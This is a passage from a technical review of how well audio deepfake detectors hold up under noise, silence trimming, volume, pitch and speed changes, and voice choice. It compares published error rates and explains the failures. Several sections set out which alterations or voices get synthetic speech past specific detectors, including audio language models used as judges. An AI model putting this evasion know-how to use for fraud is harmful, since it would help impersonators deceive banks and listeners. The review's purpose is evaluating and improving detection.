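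The type of noise also mattered for older detectors. In *Spoofing Detection Goes Noisy*, Hanilçi, Kinnunen and colleagues (2016) trained simple statistical detectors on clean speech and tested them on noisy speech. With a standard set of spectral features, the equal error rate rose from 0.84% to 15.75% in white noise at 20 dB, to 7.23% in a babble of voices and to 3.51% in car noise. A set of phase features had the lowest error rate of eight sets on clean speech (0.15%) but the highest in white noise at 20 dB (37.64%). Detectors of this kind are obsolete, so these rates don't show how current ones would perform.

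### Masking and imitation

Vocoders leave faint faults in synthetic speech, and noise at the same frequencies can mask them. A synthetic clip then contains less evidence that it is synthetic, so its score for being genuine rises and more synthetic clips pass.

Noise can also look like a trace of synthesis. It disturbs the phase of the signal and adds irregular energy at high frequencies, much as a poor vocoder does. Real speech then scores lower, and the detector rejects more of it. Synthetic clips also score lower, which looks like an improvement if only those clips are tested.

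Sen and colleagues give evidence for both in their error analysis. They found that their detectors tended to class noisy bona fide speech as synthetic, and attribute this to distortions that resemble synthesis artefacts. They also found that errors clustered at 5 dB and below, where they think the noise dominates the frequencies at which the detectors normally find the artefacts.

The training data may determine which effect is stronger. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) warns that in some older datasets, including ASVspoof 2019, noise patterns differ between real and synthetic speech. Detectors trained on such data can learn to treat poor quality as a sign of synthesis, and then label every re-recorded clip as synthetic, including clips of real speech.

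Noise in the pauses can also change a detector's verdict. Elabid and Arar (2026) report in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* that bona fide clips in ASVspoof 2019 begin and end with longer silences than synthetic ones, and that detectors use this difference. They trained a small classifier on each of the 12 layers of a frozen WavLM encoder. When they trimmed the silence from the test clips only, the equal error rate rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) describes the reverse experiment, with the speech blanked out and only the silences left. AASIST still had an equal error rate of 11.2%, compared with 1.59% on complete clips.

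Noise at the levels common in these studies removes such silence. Elabid and Arar count a stretch as silent if it is more than 40 dB below the loudest moment of the clip. Noise at an SNR of 20 dB is above that threshold unless the loudest moment is more than 20 dB above the average level of the speech.

The effect of added noise on the verdict depends on what the detector has learned about silence. King (2026) notes in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that digital silence (stretches with no energy) gave detectors very high accuracy in some ASVspoof challenges. Added noise fills those stretches, so a detector that relies on them to recognise synthetic speech would mistake more of it for real speech. But a detector can also use natural pauses as evidence of a real speaker. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* reports that AASIST, trained on ordinary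 clips, tended to label speech without silence as synthetic. If filling a pause with noise has the same effect as removing the pause, AASIST should be more likely to label noisy speech as synthetic.

The detector based on prediction coefficients depended heavily on pauses. Retrained without the silent stretches of ASVspoof 2019, it had an equal error rate of 29.9%, compared with 6.4% when retrained without the voiced stretches. But the spectrum of the noise must matter as well as its presence in the pauses, because pink noise at 20 dB did far less harm on that dataset than white noise did, though it fills the pauses with as much power.

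### Noise on synthetic clips only

Wu and colleagues tested four detectors with their published weights: RawNet2, AASIST, Res-TSSDNet and SAMO. Res-TSSDNet works on the raw waveform, like the first two, and SAMO has the same architecture as AASIST but a different training method. They added noise only to the synthetic clips in the evaluation part of ASVspoof 2019 and kept the threshold from clean audio. The results are false acceptance rates, in per cent. The everyday sounds are all at 20 dB.

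| Detector | No noise | White, 25 dB | White, 20 dB | White, 15 dB | Wind | Rain | Footsteps | Coughing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 4.60 | 7.44 | 10.09 | 18.00 | 4.02 | 8.68 | 2.95 | 4.30 |
| Res-TSSDNet | 1.63 | 29.80 | 39.23 | 51.28 | 36.68 | 40.37 | 12.55 | 1.68 |
| AASIST | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| SAMO | 1.09 | 1.40 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

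In white noise at 15 dB, the number of synthetic clips that Res-TSSDNet accepted rose from about 1,040 to about 32,760. The number that AASIST accepted fell from about 530 to about 45. The recordings, noise and threshold rule were the same, so the difference must come from the detectors.

For Res-TSSDNet, rain and wind were about as harmful as white noise at the same level, while coughing had no real effect. This is consistent with a cough being short and leaving most of a clip untouched. RawNet2 accepted more clips in rain, as it did in white noise, but slightly fewer in wind. These figures may not be typical of rain or wind in general, because Wu and colleagues chose their environmental noise by testing how effective it was.

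The fall in the false acceptance rate for AASIST and SAMO fits imitation, and it fits the finding that AASIST is more likely to classify speech without silence as synthetic. The rise for RawNet2 and Res-TSSDNet has at least two possible explanations. The noise may have masked the traces of synthesis, or these two networks may have treated a noisy background as a sign of a real recording. A false acceptance rate at one threshold cannot distinguish between these explanations.

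Both effects may occur in one detector, SAMO. Its false acceptance rate went up slightly at 25 dB and down at 20 and 15 dB, which would happen if light noise hid some traces of synthesis and the detector treated heavier noise as a sign of synthesis. But the rise amounts to about 200 clips and comes from a single set of weights.

### Noise and low volume together

Wu and colleagues also applied their alterations in pairs. Low volume and white noise together were much more effective against RawNet2 and Res-TSSDNet than either alteration alone. RawNet2's false acceptance rate was about 37% at a tenth of the volume, 18% in white noise at 15 dB, and about 86% with both. If the two alterations had let clips through independently, the expected rate would have been 1 − (1 − 0.37) × (1 − 0.18), or about 48%. Res-TSSDNet's rate was 10% with low volume, 51% with noise, and about 74% with both. The rates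 for AASIST and SAMO rose only to about 13% and 10%, a little above their rates for low volume alone.

These quiet clips still have an SNR of 15 dB. If the program lowers the volume after adding the noise, it lowers the speech and the noise together, and if it does so before, it scales the noise to the quieter speech. Either way the result is the same noisy clip at a tenth of the amplitude, and someone who turns up the volume will hear no difference. As expected, the published rates for the two orders are almost identical, at 86.47% and 86.45%.

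The jump from 18% to 86% therefore reflects RawNet2's sensitivity to the absolute size of the numbers in the file, not more noise. Wu and colleagues point out that a detector can counter volume changes by first bringing every input to a standard level, and many systems do this. Elabid and Arar, for example, scale each clip to the same peak. With such a step, RawNet2's rate for the pair would probably fall back towards its rate for noise alone. The 86% is a fair result for RawNet2 as published, but a poor estimate of how a well-built service would respond to a quiet, noisy call.

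Some other entries in the same results look like copying errors. For three of the four detectors, the rates labelled "wind" match the earlier rates for rain, and three consecutive figures for Res-TSSDNet are identical to those for AASIST. The agreement between the two orders is a reason to trust the results for volume and white noise in particular.

### Noise on both kinds of speech

Li, Chen and Wei (2025) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, which appeared at the CODASPY security conference in 2026. They tested ten detectors against 18 kinds of alteration, including three kinds of noise: white noise, background sounds and music, each at levels from 5 to 40 dB. Five detectors were purpose-built, including RawNet2 and AASIST. The other five added a small classifier to a large pretrained audio model, such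 as Whisper or HuBERT.

All ten detectors were trained and tested on WaveFake, a dataset of about 196 hours of synthetic speech from six vocoders, based on recordings of one woman reading aloud. On clean clips, eight of the ten had equal error rates below 0.7%. Li and colleagues chose this easy starting point so that any later errors would come from the alterations. They measured accuracy at the threshold that gives the equal error rate, and based their conclusions on recordings that still scored at least 3 out of 5 for quality on ViSQOL.

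Most of the detectors tested were robust to noise but much more vulnerable to compression and to edits such as pitch shifting. Detectors with large pretrained models generally did best in strong noise. Performance dropped substantially overall at 5 dB, but one of these detectors, Wave2Vec2BERT, still performed well. Adding music caused problems for only three detectors, including RawNet2, and the quality score stayed above 3 even at 5 dB.

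Li and colleagues also tested a commercial detector from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, designed to recognise the company's own output. It failed to flag some clips with added background sounds or music, mainly at high severity. With ten clips per setting, the test could miss failures that affect only a few per cent of recordings.

Müller and colleagues also found little effect from noise in their replay study. They added noise to real and synthetic clips at random SNRs from 15 to 40 dB and tested a detector that combines wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST. Its accuracy on bona fide speech did not change. On clips from four text-to-speech systems, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.3 percentage points to a gain of 3.1. Playing the synthetic clips through a loudspeaker and recording them again lowered accuracy by roughly 30 to 40 points, so the acoustics of rooms and equipment may be a more serious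 problem than added noise. However, the noise was often light. If the SNRs were spread evenly over the range, three fifths of the clips were above 25 dB.

Sen and colleagues covered much heavier noise, with signal-to-noise ratios from 35 dB down to −5 dB in steps of 5 dB. They combined speech from the deepfake part of ASVspoof 2021 with recordings of homes, offices, streets and transport. They had detectors make the usual two-way decision and also sort clips into four classes: clean real, noisy real, clean synthetic and noisy synthetic. The four classes let them see which kinds of clip a detector confused with each other.

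When the encoders were frozen, so that training adjusted only the final layer, the detectors performed well on clean speech and poorly at low SNRs. WavLM was the most robust of the three encoders. Fine-tuning the encoders reduced the errors, especially between 10 and 0 dB. The detectors mistook noisy real speech for synthetic even though training mixed noise into about half the clips, so unfamiliarity with noise does not fully explain these errors. A single adjustable layer may be unable to separate real from synthetic speech when a frozen encoder represents them alike.

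Sen and colleagues do not report how often this mistake occurred, and they give no confidence intervals. Their equal error rates are firmer evidence that noise harms detection. They calculated these rates separately at each noise level, which resets the threshold and cancels any uniform shift in the scores. The rise in the rates therefore means that noise made the scores of real and synthetic speech overlap more. Noise had hidden some of the difference between them, or it had lowered the scores of some real speakers much more than those of others.

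Removing the noise before detection has had mixed results. In Li and colleagues' tests, a commercial speech enhancer improved accuracy, most clearly on noisy clips. Wiener filtering, a classic noise-reduction method, did not help in a preliminary test by Wu and colleagues. *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025) tested four detectors and found that their robustness to noise varied widely. It warns that denoising can also remove the cues that detectors need. This is a natural risk if the cues are faint and irregular, since a denoiser cannot separate the irregularities left by a vocoder from others.

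### How far the designs explain the disagreement

| | Wu and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Sen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test speech | ASVspoof 2019, mostly unfamiliar generators | WaveFake, the same six vocoders as in training | ASVspoof 2021, deepfake part |
| Noise levels | 15 to 25 dB | 5 to 40 dB, with a quality limit | −5 to 35 dB |
| Noisy clips | Synthetic only | Apparently both classes | Both classes |
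| Threshold | Fixed on clean audio | At the equal error rate | Reset at each noise level |
| Noise in training | None | None in the main tests | In about half the clips |

Much of the difference between the conclusions of Li and colleagues and those of Sen and colleagues comes from the range of noise levels they counted. Both found serious damage at about 5 dB. Li and colleagues set aside white noise and background sounds that bring the quality score below 3, because they consider such recordings unlikely to be useful, and call most detectors robust based on the rest. Sen and colleagues give full weight to the worst levels. Excluding the noisiest recordings makes sense when the concern is a forger who needs a convincing recording, but a bank whose customers call from railway platforms needs to count them.

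The threshold matters more for the comparison with Wu and colleagues. If noise raises the scores of real speech too, Res-TSSDNet's 51% could be much lower under Li and colleagues' method. But a good result does not always require a new threshold, since Müller and colleagues kept theirs fixed at 50% and still found that mild noise changed their results little.

WaveFake is also an easier test. A detector trained on all six vocoders and only one speaker can lose part of the evidence and still classify speech correctly. Silence is probably a weak cue in this dataset, because a vocoder that rebuilds a real recording should reproduce its pauses. Noise that fills the pauses would then remove a cue from ASVspoof 2019 that WaveFake lacks.

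None of this explains why AASIST and Res-TSSDNet responded in opposite ways in the same experiment. Neither was trained on noisy speech, so training did not determine which way noise should move the score, and the direction may be largely accidental for each network. Testing noisy bona fide speech would at least show whether AASIST's apparent strength comes with more false rejections of real speakers. Anyone could run that test, since Wu and colleagues have published their code and the evaluation set has only 7,355 bona fide clips.

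## Changes of pitch and speed

Most of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested coped with moderate noise, but changes of pitch and speed harmed their performance much more, even when the audio quality stayed acceptable. In *CLAD*, however, Wu and colleagues found that all four of their detectors caught synthetic speech more often after it was stretched. One reason for the conflict is that *CLAD* altered only synthetic clips, as in the noise experiments. Another is that changes of "pitch" and "speed" include several operations that affect a recording differently.

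### Four operations

A pitch shift multiplies the fundamental frequency by the same factor throughout the recording and leaves the duration alone. An octave is a doubling of frequency, and a semitone is a twelfth of an octave, so a shift of $n$ semitones gives

$$F_0' = F_0 \cdot 2^{n/12}$$

A voice at 120 Hz rises to about 135 Hz at +2 semitones and to 240 Hz at +12.

A change of pitch variance keeps the average pitch and makes the movements around it larger or smaller. If $F_0(t)$ is the pitch at time $t$, $\bar{F}$ is its average over the utterance and $k$ is the scaling factor,

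$$F_0'(t) = \bar{F} + k\,\bigl(F_0(t) - \bar{F}\bigr)$$

Suppose a speaker's pitch rises from 100 Hz to 120 Hz and then to 140 Hz. With $k = 1.5$, the values become 90, 120 and 150 Hz, which sounds livelier. With $k = 0.5$, they become 110, 120 and 130 Hz, which sounds flatter. The standard deviation scales with $k$ and the variance with $k^2$, so $k = 1.5$ raises the standard deviation from 16.3 to 24.5 Hz.

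A shift of +2 semitones turns the same three values into 112, 135 and 157 Hz and raises their standard deviation to 18.3 Hz, although the melody is the same. A study that measures variance in hertz would therefore record a plain pitch shift as an increase in pitch variation. Converting the pitch to semitones before computing the variance avoids this.

Time stretching changes a clip's duration but not its pitch. At a speed factor of 1.25, a 10-second clip lasts 8 seconds and a 120 Hz voice stays at 120 Hz. Resampling, which here means squeezing or spreading the waveform in time, changes both, like playing a record at the wrong speed. At the same factor, the clip lasts 8 seconds but the voice rises nearly 4 semitones, to 150 Hz.

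### Inside a phase vocoder

To resample audio, software only has to calculate values between the existing samples. Stretching is harder because the software has to make the sound longer or shorter without changing its frequencies. The usual tool is a phase vocoder, which is different from the vocoder in a text-to-speech system. A phase vocoder works in five steps.

1. It cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, whose starting points are $H_a$ samples apart, and takes the Fourier transform of each. The result is a magnitude and a phase for each of a set of evenly spaced frequency bins.
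2. It compares the phase in each bin with the phase in the same bin one frame earlier. The difference gives the exact frequency $\omega$ of the sound in that bin.
3. It places the frames at a new spacing, $H_s$. To make a clip 10% longer, $H_s$ is 1.1 times $H_a$.
4. It gives each bin in frame $m$ a new phase, $\varphi'_m = \varphi'_{m-1} + \omega_m H_s$, so that the wave continues at its original frequency across the wider gap.
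5. It turns the frames back into waveforms and adds them together where they overlap.

Stretching largely preserves the magnitudes but changes the phases. Step 4 keeps the phase of each bin consistent over time, but not with the phases of the other bins. In a real voice, each closing of the vocal folds sets off all the harmonics together. Stretched speech loses some of that alignment, and a listener may notice smeared consonants or a slight hollowness. The effect on a detector may be greater, since phase errors are among the traces that vocoders leave in synthetic speech.

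To shift pitch by $n$ semitones, software usually stretches the clip by a factor of $2^{n/12}$ without changing its pitch, then resamples it to its original length. For a shift of +2 semitones, a 4-second clip at 120 Hz becomes a 4.49-second clip at 120 Hz, and resampling then shortens it to 4 seconds and raises it to 135 Hz.

Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, explain what the two stages do to traces of synthesis. Many music generators use transposed convolutions, network layers that turn a coarse signal into a finer one, and these leave peaks of energy at frequencies that depend only on the network's architecture. Stretching changes the strength of the peaks but not their position. Resampling moves all of them. If the new signal is $s(\alpha t)$, a peak at frequency $f$ moves to $\alpha f$. (The paper prints the factor as $1/\alpha$,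 which is the wrong way round for its own definition.)

Raising the pitch by 2 semitones moves a peak at 7 kHz to 7.9 kHz. Speech sampled 16,000 times a second can't contain frequencies above 8 kHz, so everything that started above 7.1 kHz is lost. Lowering the pitch by 2 semitones leaves the band above 7.1 kHz empty, which a detector could mistake for a trace of synthesis or of an old telephone line.

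Dugelay and colleagues tested detectors on songs from the generator Suno v5, played at random speeds between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original. An earlier detector, which looks for the peaks at fixed frequencies, had an F1 score of 0.998 on unaltered tracks but 0.008 on altered ones, because it flagged almost none of them. Their own detector puts frequency on a logarithmic axis. Changing the speed by a factor $\alpha$ then shifts the whole pattern without changing its shape, since $\log(\alpha f) = \log f + \log \alpha$. The detector slides a template along the axis and takes the best match. Trained only on unaltered music, it reached an area under the curve of 0.986 on the altered tracks.

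Pitch shifting was harder for the detector because of the stretching stage. Even after the detector was trained on tracks with altered speed, its F1 score on pitch-shifted Suno v5 songs was 0.279, while the area under the curve was 0.963. Its scores still separated most synthetic songs from real ones, but the synthetic songs' scores had fallen below the threshold.

Some speech synthesisers leave similar peaks. In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained five small networks, each to detect one kind of fault, including narrow tonal peaks. On newer datasets, the network for peaks responded strongly to only a few generators, whereas those for degraded phase and over-smooth spectra responded to many. Shifting the peaks therefore probably matters less for speech than for music, and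 the phase vocoder's effect on phase probably matters more.

### Stretched speech in *CLAD*

*CLAD* compares stretching with resampling. The figures are false acceptance rates, in per cent, on the synthetic clips of ASVspoof 2019, with the threshold set on unaltered audio.

| Detector | Unaltered | Stretch, 0.9 | Stretch, 0.95 | Stretch, 1.05 | Stretch, 1.1 | Resampled to 15,000 Hz | Resampled to 17,000 Hz |
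|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 4.60 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 3.82 | 3.67 |
| AASIST | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 1.25 |
| Res-TSSDNet | 1.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 2.08 |
| SAMO | 1.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 1.55 |

Stretching the audio by as little as 5% in either direction removed at least 90% of RawNet2's false acceptances. Wu and colleagues attribute this to audible artefacts from the Fourier transform and its inverse, which resemble the artefacts in synthetic speech.

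The resampling results suggest that the phase vocoder, more than the change of tempo, gave the stretched clips away. The original files have 16,000 samples a second. If a detector reads a file with 17,000 as though it had 16,000, the speech is about 6% slower and a semitone lower. A file with 15,000 is about 7% faster and a semitone higher. The detectors probably received speech changed in this way, because they take a fixed number of samples. If so, the changes of speed were about as large as in the stretching test, but their effect was mostly small, except on Res-TSSDNet at 15,000 Hz.

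Stretching also made other attacks much less effective. A fade alone got 31% of synthetic clips past AASIST, but fewer than 1% got past when the fade was combined with stretching. White noise at 15 dB alone got half the synthetic clips past Res-TSSDNet. Stretching the clips after adding the noise reduced that to zero. Stretching them before adding the noise reduced it to 7.5%, perhaps because the noise then covered some of the vocoder's artefacts.

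The artefacts may have been unusually strong, however, because Wu and colleagues used frames of only 128 samples, or 8 milliseconds. One cycle of a 120 Hz voice takes 8.3 milliseconds, so a frame does not hold a full cycle, and the bins are too wide to separate neighbouring harmonics. Step 2 of the phase vocoder assumes that each bin contains a single tone, which is false here. The audio library Librosa uses frames of 2,048 samples by default, sixteen times as long. Smoother stretching might leave fewer artefacts for a detector to find, but *CLAD* does not test it.

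### The effect on real speech

Li and colleagues shifted pitch by up to 2 semitones and changed speed by factors from 0.7 to 1.5. Both changes seriously worsened the performance of most of the ten detectors they tested, including the ones with large pretrained models that had done best in noise. Li and colleagues suggest that pitch shifting distorts fine spectral detail and that stretching disrupts patterns over time. ElevenLabs' detector for its own synthetic voices missed stretched clips at every speed they tried, but it caught all of the few pitch-shifted clips.

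Li and colleagues do not state whether they altered the real recordings as well as the synthetic ones. They probably did, since they report equal error rates and areas under the curve for the altered test sets as a whole. If so, and if stretching makes all speech look synthetic, their results would not in principle contradict *CLAD*. But they trained their detectors on another dataset and present these results only as graphs, so their study is not enough to confirm this explanation.

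Wu, Ge and colleagues (2025), a different team with a similar name, provide better evidence in *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech*. Like *CLAD*, they used the published weights of AASIST and the evaluation part of ASVspoof 2019, and they got the same equal error rate of 0.83% on unaltered audio. They appear to have altered both real and synthetic speech. The table gives equal error rates in per cent.

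| Detector | Unaltered | White noise, 5 to 15 dB | Time stretch, 0.5 to 2.0 | Pitch shift, up to 5 semitones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.83 | 18.06 | 66.53 | 66.12 |
| wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST | 0.23 | 1.95 | 44.42 | 48.36 |

The second detector, whose training had included similar noise, performed close to chance on stretched and pitch-shifted speech. AASIST did worse than chance, so it tended to score altered synthetic speech as more human than altered human speech. Pitch shifting also defeated the two watermarking systems in the study.

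At the threshold where AASIST's two error rates are equal, it accepts 66.5% of the stretched synthetic clips and rejects 66.5% of the stretched real ones. Raising the threshold can only add rejections, and lowering it can only add acceptances, so at least one of the two rates must be 66.5% or more at the threshold set on unaltered audio. In *CLAD*, almost no stretched synthetic clips passed at that threshold. If the clips in the later study behaved the same way, AASIST would have rejected at least 66.5% of the stretched real clips.

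The pitch and speed results in Müller and colleagues' *DeePen* are similar. It makes sense that detectors would lose more accuracy on real speech, because the change adds vocoder marks to a recording that had none. A synthetic clip already has the marks of one vocoder, so a second adds little.

But I would expect that to make the two classes' scores overlap, giving an equal error rate near 50%. It does not explain why AASIST's rate rose above 50%, which means it ranked the classes the wrong way round.

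The two studies also stretched speech by different amounts. *CLAD* stayed within 10%, while the later study went as far as half and double speed. Their findings therefore probably agree for mild stretching, but this is unproven.

Misclassifying real speech matters outside the laboratory because people change the speed of recordings for innocent reasons. Dugelay and colleagues mention creators who speed up music to fit TikTok videos, and the same edit alters any speech in the clip. A platform that ran AASIST on such videos could label many real speakers as synthetic.

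### Pitch shifts and the speaker's identity

Wu and colleagues left pitch shifting out of *CLAD* because it can sound unnatural as well as obscure the speaker or the content.

This is a good reason when the shift is large. *Pitch Imperfect* (Warren, Olszewski et al., 2025) gives typical average pitches of about 125 Hz for men and 210 Hz for women, a gap of 9 semitones. A shift of 5 semitones covers more than half of that gap, and an octave, at 12 semitones, is larger than the whole gap. The usual method also moves the resonances of the vocal tract by the same factor as the pitch, so the speaker seems to have a smaller or larger head and throat.

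The reason is weaker for a shift of 1 or 2 semitones. The speaker in the example above, who goes from 100 to 140 Hz, covers nearly 6 semitones in one utterance. Li and colleagues found that shifts within 2 semitones seriously damaged detection while the audio quality stayed acceptable, although their quality score does not test whether the voice is still recognisable. The speaker-similarity limit in *Proteus* would be a suitable check for that. A shift also leaves the words unchanged, and some frauds need only a believable voice, not a particular person's. The objection about unnatural sound applies equally to time stretching, which *CLAD* includes and describes as producing noticeable artefacts.

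Uddin and colleagues tested pitch shifts of 1, 5 and 12 semitones in both directions. The average area under the curve fell from 0.75 to 0.57 for the six detectors that work on the raw waveform and from 0.86 to 0.50 for the six that work on spectrograms. The waveform comparison is more reliable, because the spectrogram results include some of the impossible pairs of figures described earlier.

That average combines very different results across datasets. The waveform detectors' scores fell only from 0.98 to 0.90 on ASVspoof 2019, but from 0.65 to 0.34 on WaveFake, which was absent from their training. Uddin and colleagues do not report results by the size of the shift, so the effect of the small shifts is unknown.

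Voice-disorder classifiers sort recordings into healthy and pathological voices. In *Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning-Based Voice Disorder Detection Systems*, Perelli, Panzino and colleagues (2024) tried to make six of them label healthy voices as pathological. Changing the pitch reduced the share of healthy voices classified correctly in every case, though by less than adding a loud low tone did. The size of the shift seemed to make little difference, except for a shift of one semitone down. This would be expected if the processing itself did most of the harm, but the recordings were few and short, and voice-disorder classifiers may rely on different features from detectors of synthetic speech.

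### Pitch variance on its own

Researchers have long suspected that the pitch of synthetic speech moves too little. *Audio Deepfake Detection Based on a Combination of F0 Information* (2022) describes it as "still too average". In *Detection and Evaluation of Human and Machine Generated Speech in Spoofing Attacks* (2020), Gao, Lian and colleagues hypothesize that machine speech is too consistent, and propose the entropy of the pitch sequence, a measure of its unpredictability, as a feature for detectors. If they are right, increasing the pitch variance might make synthetic speech look more human.

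No published study appears to test how changing pitch variance alone affects detectors. Nguyen and colleagues list pitch variance as a possible attack setting, but their own attack does not include a pitch shift.

The closest experiment to a test of pitch variance is the autotune test by Li and colleagues, in which software moved the pitch to the nearest note of a musical scale. In a major scale, the nearest note is never more than a semitone away, so the average pitch hardly changes, but the smooth pitch curve turns into steps. AASIST and four other detectors stayed fairly stable. RawNet2 and Wave2Vec2BERT did worse in every key, and Li and colleagues suggest these two rely more on fine pitch movement or on details of the raw waveform. However, autotune does not systematically widen or narrow the variance, and it also processes the waveform. A proper test of pitch variance would need a control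 that runs the same software with $k = 1$, which applies the processing without changing the pitch.

Negroni and colleagues altered the pitch of real speech to train a detector rather than attack one. They either pulled the pitch curve towards its median and smoothed it, or raised, lowered and shuffled short segments. A small network then learned to tell the altered curves from the originals, using ten summary figures such as variability and rate of change.

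This was the weakest of their five networks. Its area under the curve was 77.6% on speech from a generator that joins recorded fragments, while the other four scored between 84.8% and 98.5% on the generators chosen for them. The network also responded weakly to most other generators. Pitch may be a poor cue, in which case an attacker would gain little by correcting it. But the main test used a generator whose typical fault is sudden jumps, so it is weak evidence about flat pitch.

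Widening the variance would not necessarily make a pitch curve natural, either. The formula enlarges the existing movements, including the wrong ones, and makes every jump steeper. *Phoneme-Level Deepfake Detection Across Emotional Conditions Using Self-Supervised Embeddings* (2026) describes two systems that make neutral speech sound emotional. Both broadly matched the raised pitch range of an angry voice, but their pitch changed abruptly where the real voice moved smoothly. Ordinary voice conversion may leave nothing to correct, because it usually copies the pitch curve of a human speaker (*Audio Deepfake Detection*, 2023).

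### A detector built on pitch

Warren and colleagues built a detector that receives only measurements of the voice. It uses the mean and standard deviation of F0, the mean and standard deviation of the harmonics-to-noise ratio (how much of the sound is regular vibration), and two measures of irregularity, jitter and shimmer. Jitter compares the lengths $T_i$ of successive vibrations of the vocal folds:

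$$\text{jitter} = \frac{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} |T_i - T_{i+1}|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i} \times 100\%$$

If the vibrations alternate between 8.2 and 8.4 milliseconds, jitter is 0.2 / 8.3, or 2.4%. Shimmer is the same calculation for their amplitudes.

On the deepfake part of ASVspoof 2021, the detector was 93% accurate, which is lower than the 96.3% a program would get by calling every clip synthetic. Its equal error rate was 24.7%, within the range of the competition's four baseline systems (22.4% to 25.6%). Pitch and voice quality contain some evidence of synthesis, but a detector that uses nothing else makes too many mistakes to rely on.

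Jitter, shimmer and mean F0 had the most influence on the detector's output. The standard deviation of F0, the feature closest to pitch variance, was not among them. In the stretches of speech that most influenced the detector, real voices had less jitter and shimmer than synthetic ones. This fits poorly with Gao and colleagues' hypothesis that machines are too consistent, although jitter measures irregularity from one vibration to the next, not how pitch changes over a sentence.

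Warren and colleagues also tested what they call an adaptive attacker. They used RawNet2's gradients to compute faint noise for 2,800 clips, changing each sample by at most 0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1. RawNet2's accuracy fell to 0.7%. Their own detector's accuracy hardly changed on the same clips, because such faint noise does not change the measured pitch. They add that an attacker cannot compute gradients through their pitch tracker because it is not differentiable.

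However, the attacker had adapted to RawNet2, so this tested only whether the attack transferred to the pitch-based detector. An attacker could still search for a successful attack by querying that detector or, more simply, change the pitch. Shifting a voice by resampling multiplies every $T_i$ by the same number, which leaves jitter unchanged but directly changes mean F0, one of the three most influential features. Warren and colleagues did not test such changes. They warn that people who speak in a monotone or have a voice disorder may come across as synthetic, so the detector could reject unaltered recordings of some real speakers.

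## Changes of the speaker's voice

An attacker using speech software can evade a detector by having a different voice read the same script, without processing the sound afterwards. One model detected 74.3% of synthetic clips in one stock voice and 0.5% in another, with no changes to the wording and no added noise. But changing the voice alters many properties of a recording at once, and most studies have tested too few voices to separate their effects.

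### Three ways to change a voice

The simplest way to change a recording's voice profile, or speaker identity, is to choose another stock voice in the same text-to-speech system. Kokoro, a small open system, has male and female voices with American and British accents. Another way is to clone a known person's voice, which some systems can do from a single recording. The third way is voice conversion, which starts from a recording of a different speaker. *Defense Against Synthetic Speech* (2026) describes one common type, retrieval-based conversion, which keeps the source speaker's words and prosody but changes the timbre to the target speaker's.

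A new stock voice or clone changes other properties of the speech besides the speaker's identity. Its pitch range may be higher or wider, and its resonances suggest a longer or shorter vocal tract. A faster voice fits more words into the four seconds that many detectors examine. A developer may also have trained one stock voice on hours of clean recordings and another on a few noisy minutes, and the second will probably have more audible faults.

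Switching to another synthesiser is a different intervention because it replaces the networks that leave the traces. In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two synthesisers. A detector flagged 55.90% of the clips from YourTTS, an older open system, 12.55% of those from their own system, and 8.05% of the genuine recordings. Both synthesisers were tested on the same speakers, so the difference between them came from the software. Comparing a stock voice from one system with a clone from another changes both the voice and the software.

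### Accuracy before any change of wording

Two studies of rewording attacks also measured how often detectors caught synthetic clips in each voice with the original wording, which separates the effect of the voice from that of the wording. In *SARA*, Nguyen and colleagues used four Kokoro voices. The table gives the percentage of synthetic clips that each audio language model caught. The first number is for when the model gave only a verdict, and the second is for when it gave reasons first.

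| Model | American female | American male | British female | British male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.5 / 97.4 | 12.7 / 40.5 | 55.7 / 98.4 | 74.3 / 98.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0 / 65.1 | 46.9 / 92.1 | 4.0 / 77.0 | 91.3 / 90.6 |
| Gemma-3n | 3.1 / 54.4 | 93.1 / 86.0 | 94.7 / 75.8 | 99.4 / 89.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 44.9 / 98.3 | 98.9 / 98.9 | 39.2 / 98.4 | 86.8 / 98.8 |
| Phi-4 | 88.3 / 72.8 | 98.1 / 95.5 | 100 / 99.4 | 99.9 / 99.5 |

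Granite and Gemma-3n were about 99.9% accurate on ASVspoof 2019 when they gave only verdicts, so part of the drop must come from an unfamiliar synthesiser. But the synthesiser cannot explain why Gemma-3n missed 97% of the clips in the American female voice and at most 7% in each of the other voices.

The same voice can also be easy to detect in one case and hard in another. When Granite gave reasons, it caught 97.4% of the clips in the American female voice but only 40.5% in the American male voice, its weakest result. Accent may matter too. When the models gave only verdicts, they caught the British voice more often than the American voice of the same sex in eight of ten comparisons. The models were trained on ASVspoof 2019, whose speakers come from a corpus recorded in Edinburgh, so the British voices may have been closer to their training data.

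These figures cover only synthetic clips, so they do not show whether Granite fails to distinguish real from synthetic voices of American women or is merely biased towards labelling such voices "real".

The choice of voice could matter more than any later change in a fraud that needs only a believable stranger. Granite already missed almost all the synthetic clips in the American female voice before rewording, so the 100% attack success rate for that voice covers only about one clip in 200. Someone impersonating a particular person cannot choose the voice so freely.

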